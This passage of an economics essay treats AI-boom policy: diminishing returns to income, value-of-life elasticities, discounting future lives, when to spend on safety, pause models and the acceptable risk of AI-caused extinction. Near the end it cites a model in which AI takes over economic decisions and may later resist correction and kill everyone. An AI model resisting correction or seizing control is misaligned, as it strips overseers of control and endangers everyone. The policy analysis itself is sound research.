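Working hours offer another test of η at high incomes. If extra income loses value quickly as people get richer, those whose hourly pay multiplies should choose to work much less. Suppose people live only on their wages and the burden of an extra hour rises with the square of the hours they already work. If pay rises tenfold, someone working 40 hours a week would keep the same hours if η = 1 but cut back to about 22 if η = 2. An AI boom might not raise wages, so the best evidence may come from people whose pay has multiplied for other reasons and who are free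 to choose their hours.

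## How the value of life changes as people grow richer

When η is high, an extra dollar adds almost nothing to the welfare of rich descendants. They therefore give up very little by spending it on safety, so the monetary value of their lives is extremely high.

### Why the value of a life-year outpaces income

With a constant ū added to make life worth living, the well-being from a year of life is

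u(c) = ū + c^(1−η) / (1−η)

Death counts as zero, so one more year provides u(c), while one more dollar provides u′(c) = c^(−η). Dividing the first by the second gives the value of a life-year in dollars:

u(c) / u′(c) = ū × c^η − c / (η − 1)

If η is above one, the first term grows faster than the second and eventually becomes much larger. So when consumption grows at rate g, the value of a life-year ends up growing at about ηg.

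This growth in the value of a life-year cancels the largest part of the discount rate. Under the Ramsey rule, a future dollar is discounted at δ + ηg a year. Because the dollar value of a life-year grows at about ηg a year, a future life-year is discounted at only about δ, the rate of pure time preference. Apart from that discount, a life-year saved in twenty years counts for about as much as one saved today, however fast the economy grows.

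For example, in Jones's figures for the United States, a life-year is worth about $250,000, or 4.5 times the average consumption of $56,000. If today's consumption is 1 and η is 2, ū must be 5.5 to match that value, so u(c) = 5.5 − 1/c.

| Consumption | Well-being from a year of life | Value of a life-year, in years of today's consumption | Value of a life-year, in years of the person's own consumption |
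|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 540 | 54 |
| 100 | 5.49 | 54,900 | 549 |
| Unlimited | 5.5 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Becoming ten times richer adds 20 percent to a person's well-being, and even unlimited wealth adds only 22 percent, while death removes all of it. The value of a life-year therefore rises from about $250,000 to $30 million when consumption rises tenfold.

After twenty years of 10 percent growth, a life-year is worth 65 times as many dollars as today, and each dollar counts for 1/55 as much. If δ is zero, saving a year of life then is therefore worth 1.19 times as much as saving one now.

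The 22 percent figure depends on both the value of a life-year and η. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) values a life-year at six years of consumption, which lowers the gain from unlimited wealth to 17 percent. If we keep the value at 4.5 but set η at 1.5, the gain is 44 percent. If η is 1 or less, well-being has no ceiling.

The formula should also describe rich and poor people alive today, but it describes them poorly. On these numbers, an average American would give up 1.8 percent of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Someone who consumes ten times as much should give up about 22 percent, or $120,000 out of $560,000. The formula also makes well-being negative when consumption falls below 18 percent of the American average, roughly $10,000 a year, yet billions of people live on less than that and want to go on living. So η cannot be 2 at every level of income. Since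 the formula fails for people ten times poorer than Americans, it may also fail for those ten times richer.

### How much more do richer people pay for safety?

Researchers test the prediction by estimating the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 percent. If η is 2, the elasticity should be slightly above 2, but most estimates are much lower.

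Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, collected 953 estimates from 68 studies of how much extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. They put the elasticity at 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. It was highest near the bottom of the range of VSL estimates, at about 2.6, and fell to about 0.35 near the top. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, found a similar pattern in surveys that ask people what they would pay for safety, with an estimated elasticity of about 0.55 in affluent countries and 1 in poorer ones.

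The largest of these reviews, the OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, combines 276 wage studies and surveys from 49 countries, with data from 1970 to 2023. Most of its estimates are at or slightly above 1, but those for high-income countries alone run from −0.6 to 1.5, a range too wide to support a firm conclusion.

Comparisons between rich and very poor countries make some elasticities hard to believe. Viscusi and Masterman use an American VSL of $9.6 million to calculate what different elasticities imply for an average low-income country, where people earn about $620 a year. An elasticity of 0.52 gives a VSL of $931,000, or 1,500 years of income. An elasticity of 1 gives $107,000, and an elasticity of 2 gives about $1,200, less than two years of income. Hammitt and Robinson (2011) likewise find that the elasticities of 0.4 to 0.6 that American regulators usually assume make no sense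 for much poorer populations.

The relevant comparison for an AI boom, though, is between the same country before and after it gets rich, and few researchers have made it. In *Is Survival a Luxury Good?*, Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2022) studied successive samples of workers in Taiwan between 1982 and 1997. Household earnings rose by 60 percent while the estimated VSL rose fivefold, which suggests an elasticity between 2 and 5. Two other studies they review also found that the VSL rose faster than income, with an implied elasticity of 1.5 to 2 in the United States between 1940 and 1980 and 3 in the Chinese city of Chengdu between 2005 and 2016.

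Simple comparisons of this kind can mislead, because a worker's measured VSL depends partly on the job he has chosen. Hammitt and his co-authors therefore estimated how pay varied with risk in each year, used the results to calculate each worker's VSL, and related it to household income and personal characteristics. This lowered their estimate of the elasticity to between 0.65 and 0.91. They think the American estimate has the same weakness as their own first estimate.

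The OECD's estimate of the income elasticity of the VSL from changes within countries was 1.6, with a confidence interval from −1.5 to 4.8. In its data, newer studies also tend to report lower values than older ones, even after adjusting for income and method, which is puzzling if we expect the VSL to rise much faster than income.

Averages of such scattered results deserve some suspicion. Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026), in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life*, object that taking the median of widely differing studies creates an illusion of scientific consensus. Still, the evidence makes an elasticity near 1 more likely than one near 2. We can't infer much from it about people ten or a hundred times richer than Americans, because the studies include no such populations.

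### Discounting lives when the elasticity is one

If the elasticity is 1 and η is 2, the value of saving a life later falls at a rate of δ + 2g − g, or δ + g, a year, as it does for any other benefit that stays in proportion to income. At 10 percent growth, this is half the rate for a fixed sum of money, but still high. The table shows the present value of saving a life in twenty years as a percentage of the value of saving one now, with δ at zero and η at 2.

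| Income elasticity of the VSL | Discount rate for lives | 2% growth | 10% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | δ + 1.5g | 55% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 1 | δ + g | 67% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | δ + 0.5g | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 2 | δ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Whether Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme to prevent catastrophes is worth its cost can depend on the elasticity. With 10 percent growth and a fixed VSL, its benefit is only $172 billion. An elasticity of 0.5 raises the benefit to $283 billion, which is still too little, while an elasticity of 1 raises it to $467 billion, which exceeds the cost. The programme breaks even at an elasticity of about 0.84, which is within the range that the Taiwanese data support.

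Governments would also have to update the VSL much faster than they expect to. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* that the global average was 3.76 million international dollars in 2024, and they project 9.77 million by 2100. With an elasticity of 1, growth of ten percent a year would bring the same increase in less than ten years. An agency that raised its discount rate for a boom but left the VSL unchanged would value a life saved in twenty years at 1/55 of a life saved now, instead of about 1/7.

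There is a deeper problem with combining an elasticity of 1 and an η of 2. In the formula for well-being, the elasticity equals

η + 1/v

where v is the value of a life-year in years of the person's own consumption. The elasticity therefore has to be larger than η. Hammitt and colleagues describe this as a standard result in economic theory, although it need not hold if people can change their working hours, or if consumption and work complement each other closely enough.

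If we accept an elasticity of 1 and keep v at 4.5, η is only 0.78. Ten percent growth then gives a discount rate of 7.8 percent on ordinary income, rather than 20 percent, and lives saved later count for slightly more than lives saved now. Low estimates of the VSL elasticity are awkward for someone who wants to give little weight to both the incomes and the lives of rich descendants, because the lower the elasticity, the more reason there is to think that extra income keeps its value.

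A planner can avoid the inconsistency by treating η as a moral aversion to inequality, as Gollier does, but must then apply the same weights to people alive today. If η is 2 and the income elasticity of the VSL is 1, someone with ten times the average income has ten times the average VSL, but each of those dollars counts a hundredth as much. Saving that person would therefore matter a tenth as much as saving someone on an average income. Many people who would tax the rich to help the poor would reject that ranking of lives, and the case for discounting rich descendants' lives at δ + g rests on the same arithmetic.

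### Health care as a test

Because VSL studies disagree so much, it helps to look at what whole societies buy as they get richer. Health care's share of American resources rose from 5.2 percent in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000, while life expectancy rose from 68.2 to 76.9 years. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) ask whether this increase in spending was a sensible response to growing incomes.

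In the simplest version of their model, people divide their income between health care, which lengthens life, and ordinary consumption, which makes each year better. If s is the share that goes to health, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × v

where effectiveness is the percentage by which life lengthens when health spending rises by 1 percent. For example, if effectiveness is 0.04 and v is 4.5, people should spend about 15 percent of their income on health. If ordinary consumption doubles and η is 2, v rises to 10 and the best share rises to 29 percent.

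Medicine also has diminishing returns, so the share of income spent on health rises only if an extra dollar of ordinary consumption loses value faster than an extra dollar of treatment. Hall and Jones use American death rates and health spending by age to estimate these returns. They assume that technology and spending on health caused two-thirds of the decline in the death rate from causes other than accidents and homicide. For the oldest people, doubling health inputs lowers that death rate by only about 3 percent.

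Even so, with η at 2 the best health share exceeds 30 percent by 2050. Across the different assumptions tested, the share ranges from 23 to 45 percent. With η just above 1, it slowly declines because medicine's diminishing returns outweigh the rising value of life. The extra spending adds little to life expectancy, which reaches only about 81 by the middle of the century in the model.

Their estimates of the cost of saving one more life are closer to a direct test. For people in their early forties, the cost rose nearly twelvefold after inflation, from $160,000 in 1950 to $1.9 million in 2000, while income slightly more than tripled. If spending matched what people thought a life was worth, the elasticity was about 2.

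But health spending may have risen for other reasons. Insured American patients pay only part of the price of treatment themselves, and new technology gives doctors more treatments to sell. Hall and Jones reply that the health share has risen in nearly every advanced country, under very different payment systems. In *Life and Growth* (2013, final version 2016), Jones reports that it rose between 1971 and 2010 in all 16 OECD countries with data for both years.

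Comparisons between individuals within the United States, however, suggest that health spending rises much less than in proportion to income. Insurance may also explain this, since people with very different incomes often have similar coverage. Jones also cites a study that used oil prices to isolate changes in local income in the American South, where hospital spending rose by 0.7 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. Those changes were temporary and local, so they may be a poor guide to the effect of a permanent rise in a whole nation's income. Hall and Jones also relied on an early draft of the Taiwanese study to support an elasticity of about 2, but the final version no longer supports that figure.

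### Choosing slower growth for the sake of safety

A society that values life more as it gets richer might eventually turn down some growth. In *Life and Growth*, Jones first models research as a game of Russian roulette, in which each new idea usually raises consumption but has a small chance of killing everyone. If η is 1 or more, people eventually become rich enough that they choose to stop doing research.

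Suppose an idea would raise consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. With the numbers used above, people should accept it today because the gain in well-being is about twenty times the expected loss. They should refuse it once they are about 17 times richer, which would take 28 years at 10 percent growth.

Research can also make people safer, so Jones builds a second model in which scientists and workers produce either ordinary goods or life-saving ones, such as vaccines, airbags and pollution filters. The result depends on β, the percentage by which the death rate falls when people buy 1 percent more life-saving goods. If η is larger than 1 + β, scientists and workers keep moving into the life-saving sector. GDP still grows as fast as it can in the long run, but ordinary consumption grows more slowly, at 33 to 79 percent of the feasible rate over the range of values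 Jones considers plausible, with an average of 56 percent.

Choosing safety over some consumption growth would lower the discount rate in a boom, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. With η at 2 and no impatience, if ordinary consumption could grow at 10 percent but people chose 5 percent and more safety, the Ramsey rate would be 10 percent rather than 20.

Some of the evidence suggests this shift has begun. American death rates fell by 1.2 percent a year between 1960 and 2007 while real health spending rose by 4.1 percent a year, so β is at most about 0.3 and η only needs to exceed 1.3. Health's share of American research spending rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to 25 percent in 2007. In a group of large OECD economies, including the United States, it rose from 9 percent in 1991 to 16 percent in 2006. Medical equipment and drugs rose from 4 percent of American patents in 1963 to more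 than 13 percent in 1999.

Jones acknowledges limits to what these figures can prove. Health research may have followed health spending, which could have grown for unrelated reasons. The health sector also includes cosmetic surgery and knee replacements but excludes fences around swimming pools and safer highways.

### Safety at work, on the road and in the air

Workplace deaths offer evidence from outside medicine. In Taiwan, the workplace death rate in the industries that Hammitt and colleagues studied fell by almost half in fifteen years of rapid growth. It fell in every one of these industries, by 10 percent in drinks and tobacco and by as much as 76 percent in miscellaneous manufacturing.

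Safety regulation may have caused some of the decline, and so may a change in who did the dangerous work. Taiwan began to admit foreign workers around 1990 and had more than 300,000 of them by 2003. The death rates come from insurance records that left these workers out. If they took over the most hazardous jobs, the recorded rate would have fallen even if those jobs were as deadly as before. Statistics on a rich society's own citizens may therefore look the same whether it pays for machines that protect everybody or pays poorer people to do its dangerous work.

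According to Hall and Jones, fewer fatal accidents explain a substantial part of the fall in deaths among older American children and young adults since 1950. But among rich countries, income is a poor guide to road safety. Americans are richer on average than the British but several times as likely to die in traffic. Road design, speed limits and how much people drive all matter, and a country's roads can stay dangerous for decades after it could afford to make them safer.

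Economic models of pollution produce the same slowdown in consumption as Jones's model when η is above one, because people come to prefer clean air to more goods. Rich countries have cleared much of the smoke from their cities, but they still tend to emit more carbon dioxide per person than poor countries. The people who pay to remove smoke from a city also breathe its air, whereas most of the benefit of cutting carbon emissions goes to people in other countries and later generations.

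### When nobody can buy safety alone

The VSL measures what people would pay to protect themselves. A driver who buys a safer car gets most of the benefit, so growing wealth leads fairly directly to safer cars. A government can similarly use growing wealth to provide cleaner air or safer workplaces, because it can tax or regulate the people it protects, but no government does this for the whole world. Jones acknowledges that one person's safety choices can affect others, especially when the risk is existential, but he sets this aside and assumes that society allocates its resources as well as possible.

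Greater wealth can overcome some free riding, but only if the VSL rises faster than income. Suppose again that the world consists of 25 equal countries, and that a safety project costs a fixed share of world income and is just worth doing today if everyone's lives count. A country that paid for the whole project would bear 25 times its fair share of the cost, so it would act alone only once a life-year was worth 25 times as many years of consumption as it is today. With η at 2, that happens when people are about 21 times richer, after thirty years of 10 percent growth. If the VSL only keeps pace with income, no country would ever pay for the project alone.

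Wealth is less able to overcome rivalry between countries, because the fear of conquest that Shulman describes need not fade as people get richer. A government that considers defeat as bad as death would accept a 1 percent chance of an AI disaster if that lowered its chance of defeat by more than one percentage point. Growth doesn't change this comparison, because lives are at stake either way. If two rivals reason this way, their advantages cancel out and both face the added danger, even though both can afford safer systems.

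## Whether safety can be bought after the wealth arrives

Richer people may be willing to pay more for safety, but they can pay for it in time only if the danger arrives after the wealth. At 10 percent growth and η = 2, spending a million dollars on safety in twenty years is equivalent to spending $18,300 today, so waiting saves 98 percent of the cost of a sea wall that nobody needs until then. Advanced AI is different because the technology that creates the wealth may also create the danger. If the two arrive together, people have to finish the safety work while they are still relatively poor.

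### A model with two periods

Suppose that in period one people earn y₁ and spend x of it on making AI safe. AI arrives at the end of the period and kills everyone with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. If people survive, they earn a much larger income, y₂, in period two and can spend z of it on safety. Expected well-being is

u(y₁ − x) + (1 − p(x)) × β × u(y₂ − z)

where β is the weight that the planner gives to period two. Late spending, z, does not appear in p(x), so an extra dollar of it changes the total by

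−(1 − p(x)) × β × u′(y₂ − z)

This is negative for every positive β. Late spending reduces the survivors' consumption without reducing any risk, because the risk has already passed.

For example, let income be 1 in period one and 7.4 in period two, after twenty years of 10 percent growth, with u(c) = 5.5 − 1/c and β = 1. Suppose spending 5 percent of income in period one would cut the risk from 10 to 5 percent. It would lower well-being in period one by 0.053 units and raise expected well-being in period two by 0.268. Spending 5 percent of income in period two would lower well-being by only 0.007, about a seventh as much, but would bring no gain.

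The discount rate still affects how much people should spend in period one. The programme in the example is not worthwhile if β is below about 0.2, which over twenty years means a pure time preference of more than 8 percent a year. But a planner who cares that little about period two should cancel the programme rather than postpone it, because z is not a substitute for x at any discount rate.

The result depends on the danger ending once AI has arrived. If some of the danger persists, as state risk does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models, later spending can reduce it. For example, a rich society could pay for much better monitoring of its AI systems, provided it survived their arrival.

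### Reasons to wait within period one

Some of the wealth may arrive before the worst of the danger. After five years of 10 percent growth, people consume 65 percent more, and with η = 2 a dollar spent on safety reduces their well-being by only 37 percent as much as it would now. The case against sacrificing for richer descendants is therefore a reason to pay for each piece of safety work as late as possible while still finishing it before the danger comes.

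Early work may also be wasted, because researchers may not yet understand the problem and a method that controls today's systems may fail on later ones. Better AI could make safety research much cheaper. Suppose that in three years a dollar will achieve ten times as much as it does now, but there is a 30 percent chance that the danger arrives first. A dollar held back then achieves seven times as much on average as a dollar spent now. That favours holding back most of the money but spending some now, because only the early work helps if the danger arrives first, and the first dollars usually achieve the most.

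Gan compares early and late safety research in his model of a regulated AI developer. The model covers the eighteen months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. In the basic case, a twelve-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety works best at the very start, when it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent.

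The best time to pause is still the start of the eighteen months, even if better tools make safety research three times as productive by the end. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of what researchers learn also becomes obsolete along the way. In that case, the best pause begins in the tenth month and leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start. From about month 17, a pause does more harm than good, because the existing system is already dangerous and there is little later danger that new knowledge could prevent.

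In a companion paper, Gan notes that this is the opposite of what happens in the growth models of Jones and Aschenbrenner, where societies shift resources towards safety as they get richer. In Gan's model, safety knowledge gained early protects against every later system, and the computing power that safety research takes from customers becomes more valuable to them as AI improves. The danger also ends with the eighteen months, so a rich society has no later period in which to catch up. The result could reverse if safety research became more productive fast enough.

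The AI systems that would make safety research cheap are among those that people need to check. A developer that plans to have AI do most of this research must first know how to tell good research from research that only looks good. Some money therefore has to go early to methods for checking AI's work, even if nearly everything else can wait.

### What money can speed up

Money can quickly buy computing power for tests, outside experts to look for flaws, and better locks and guards for data centres. It does less to speed up work in which each step depends on the last. Some failures appear only after months of use, new researchers need years of training, and governments take time to pass laws and negotiate treaties.

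Gan's model gives illustrative numbers for this limit. Developers normally give 5 percent of their computing power to safety research. Giving it all of their computing power, twenty times as much, makes them learn only 2.7 times as fast, partly because half of normal learning comes from sources that need no dedicated computing power, such as studying the systems already in use. Even at top speed, halving the danger takes 2.9 months, so the almost six halvings needed to meet the regulator's ceiling would take at least 17 months, however rich the developer was.

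Scarce early money should therefore go first to work that takes a long time, such as developing ways for countries to check that others are complying with international limits on AI development. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI progress deliberately and asking the US government to support an international effort to develop them. If those tools take five years to build, a society that waits to start until it becomes rich in year four won't have them until year nine, however much it spends.

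### Borrowing from the boom

Government borrowing could let much richer future taxpayers pay for early safety work. But the people who buy the bonds still have to give up consumption or investment today. One country can avoid this by borrowing from another, but the world as a whole can't, because early safety work has to use engineers and computer chips that are already available.

The world can, however, shift part of the burden to richer people in the future by investing less in other things. Taking a dollar from an investment that earns 15 percent a year leaves people $20 poorer in twenty years. But if the economy grows 10 percent a year until then, they will be so much richer that the loss matters only as much as losing 37 cents today. Moving engineers and chips from making AI more capable to making it safe shifts the burden in this way, since much of the cost falls on the rich people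 who get less weight under the case against sacrifice. This works only to the extent that the same people and equipment can do both jobs.

### Adopting a technology that cannot be withdrawn

Time can also reveal whether a technology is dangerous. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each industry can use an old, safe technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and some of the industries that adopted it would then be unable to go back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so the best policy is to let the technology spread slowly at first and faster later.

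In the example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful, and the harm takes twenty years on average to appear. After twenty years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8 percent. If a disaster happened, half of the industries using the technology would be unable to abandon it, and the damage in each industry would be one to five times its output. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

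In this example, adoption should be slower when growth is faster, for two reasons. More capable technology does more damage when something goes wrong, and faster growth puts more of the technology's total value in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the output the technology provides, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

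Private companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman consider a tax on its use and a rule that lets low-risk industries adopt it freely while high-risk ones wait. The rule can work better than a single tax rate if the companies that could do the most harm to others would lose little themselves.

The model supports caution in general better than it supports any particular schedule for an AI boom. It treats a dollar as equally valuable to rich and poor people, which leaves out the main reason for discounting descendants' gains. In its example, the new technology must grow more slowly than the 4 percent discount rate, which rules out growth of 10 percent. The model also assumes that society learns about the technology's dangers at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that if using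 the technology teaches people about the dangers, trying it in a few industries could be better than waiting.

### Pausing to make AI safer

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In the simplest version of his model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries a yearly extinction risk m, and society can switch it off at any time. Society should switch it off once a year of life is worth g/m years of consumption, which is 30 years if growth is 30 percent and the yearly risk is 1 percent. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption today and η = 2, society reaches that threshold after about five years.

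Tom Houlden extends this model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024). In Houlden's version, the economy grows at 2 percent without AI, and society can pause before deployment to work on safety. A six-month pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most of the results, the pause slightly lowers the value of the future. It raises that value, by up to 3.27 percent, only when η is low and either the planner is patient or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9 percent.

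Solving the same equations directly gives an answer more favourable to pausing. With η = 2 and a pure time preference of 2 percent, people should switch AI off after about two and a half years instead of five, because the economy also grows without it. Waiting six months for the boom costs each person about 16 percent of a year's present consumption, while lowering the yearly risk from 1 to 0.9 percent is worth about 77 percent. The pause would be worthwhile even if it removed only a fiftieth of the yearly risk.

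Houlden also calculated the best length of pause, assuming that each year of waiting cuts the yearly risk by 10 or 20 percent. The original results favoured no pause in most cases. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code and said that the corrected results favour some pause in cases where the original ones favoured none.

All of these calculations assume that time reduces risk. Houlden warns that a pause is unlikely to reduce risk without investment in safety research. Likewise, in the two-period model, a longer first period lowers p only if people use the extra time for safety work.

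### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

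In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention is not enough unless capabilities advance slowly enough for prevention to keep up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the benefits of AI, believes that companies can build it safely and does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

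The delay postpones dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a median estimate of 2 to 3 days from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgements Gan also uses. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start training in January with better methods than it had in November.

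The public loses very little from a postponement of two and a half days. If it delays a rise in growth from 2 to 10 percent by the same amount, and η = 2, the income lost over the next forty years matters about as much as two days of today's consumption. If a life-year is worth 4.5 years of consumption today, a person with forty years left should accept that loss for a reduction of one in 39,000 in the risk of an early catastrophe. This calculation leaves out people who would die waiting for a cure that AI could have found sooner.

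Whether the delay provides that much safety depends on how productive safety research is. At the rate Gan uses, a month of ordinary safety work removes 8.3 percent of the later danger, so two and a half days remove 0.7 percent. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent, the delay lowers it by about one in 14,000, which is more than enough to justify it. The delay would break even at a risk of about 0.4 percent. Gan fitted the 8.3 percent rate to the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measuring it.

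Counting only those two or three days may understate the benefit. Nobody can take back stolen model weights, so Anthropic has to improve its security before the model exists. Six weeks of preparation could make this model safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. How much safer depends on what Anthropic does with the time. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a public claim if it were false.

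The harm to Anthropic is harder to judge. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But investors did not seem alarmed. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. The announcement also included other plans, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay alone.

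One of those plans may slow progress more. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table shows estimates of how far such waits would postpone each milestone. They come from Lifland and from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the same group's forecasting model. Lifland's figures assume that developers wait after every improvement throughout the period of rapid progress.

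| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Amodei wrote in September that an "extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk, but none of these measures provides that much time. If each six-week delay gained two and a half days, gaining a year would take nearly 150 such delays. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

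Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping with safety research. No company or country can wait that long alone. Once a rival catches up, the danger depends on how much the rival has spent on safety. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland therefore wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible and the United States to use the time to negotiate a joint slowdown with China.

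## Whether people alive today should accept the risk for faster growth

A joint slowdown would also postpone whatever AI can do for the sick and the old. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If safe AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. Concern for people alive today supports spending on safety, but it can also support faster development.

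Three models address broadly similar questions about how much extinction risk would be worth taking, but their limits range from 0.28 percent to 97 percent. Most of the gap comes from how each model values a year of life and whether it assumes AI makes people live longer or only makes them richer.

### What faster growth is worth

Jones compares two futures. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which means a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows at 10 percent a year, but there is a one-time chance at the start that everyone dies. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today, and he discounts future well-being by 2 percent a year, half for impatience and half for the chance of dying.

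With η = 2, expected well-being over the whole future, measured in years of today's consumption, is

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g)

The 7 in the formula is the most well-being that any amount of wealth can provide in a year. The formula gives a total well-being of 325 with 2 percent growth and 341.7 with 10 percent growth. People should therefore accept the gamble if their chance of surviving it is at least 325/341.7, or about 95.1 percent, which makes 4.9 percent the largest acceptable risk of death. An immediate jump to unlimited wealth would raise that limit only to 7.1 percent.

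The limit is 1.9 percent if η is 3 and about 35 percent if well-being is nearly logarithmic (Jones uses η = 1.01). In a 2025 talk, Jones gave the limits as 33 percent with logarithmic well-being and "2% or less" with an η of 2 or 3. The "2% or less" figure fits an η of 3 better than an η of 2.

The 33 percent comes from Jones's simpler model, in which people can switch AI off but growth then stops. With 10 percent growth, a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent and logarithmic well-being, they run AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, with a one in three chance of dying along the way. With η = 2, they stop after four and a half years. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they never start, for any value of η that Jones tries. Jones says both risk figures are made up to illustrate the trade-off.

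The limit also depends on what people give up by refusing. The table solves Jones's equation for three rates of growth without AI.

| Growth without AI | Largest acceptable risk, η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 12% | 7.0% |
| 2% | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 4% | 27% | 2.4% | 0.8% |

If people could refuse the most dangerous systems and still get 4 percent growth from safer ones, the acceptable risk would be half of Jones's figure for η = 2. Anyone who quotes such a limit should say which alternative it assumes.

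People would also disagree about the gamble because they have different amounts to gain. With η = 2, someone who consumes half the average would accept a 10 percent risk, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 2.4 percent. A single decision for everyone would therefore be too cautious for some people and too risky for others.

### Why another planner accepts almost no risk

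In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner argue that growth of 20 to 30 percent requires AI systems to take over the main decisions in the economy, because waiting for people to decide would slow everything down. Growth would otherwise continue at 1.75 percent. A takeover might raise it to 30 percent, but AI that does not share human goals might kill everyone.

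In their central case, η is 1.5 and pure time preference is 3 percent. A planner who cares about human well-being should then develop such AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. Growiec and Prettner also examine dangers that appear later:

- If extinction is certain to follow at a known date, the planner accepts only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover.
- If AI begins with the right goals but may resist correction and kill everyone after 50 years, the chance of this must be below 1.2 percent, alongside a 0.003 percent risk at the start.
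- If the yearly risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never accepts.

The 0.28 percent is far below the risk Jones's planner would accept, even though this η is lower than 2 and the promised growth is three times as fast, because life is valued much more highly here. The results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they would need for life to be barely worth living. For an average American, that minimum would be little more than a dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $24 million at American levels, compared with Jones's $250,000.

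Replacing the 430 with Jones's six years of consumption raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. With η = 2, the same correction raises it from roughly one in 87,000 to about 8 percent. The very low limits are therefore weak evidence about how much risk people should take. If people could keep control of AI and still have 5 percent growth, the corrected limit would fall from 16 percent to 10 percent.

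Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up for safety if nobody could stop AI. They set η at 1 here, because at higher values the planner would give up almost everything. People should give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, and 92 percent to avoid certain extinction after 100 years. Even someone who put the chance of extinction at only 1 percent at the start and 1 percent after 50 years should give up at least a tenth.

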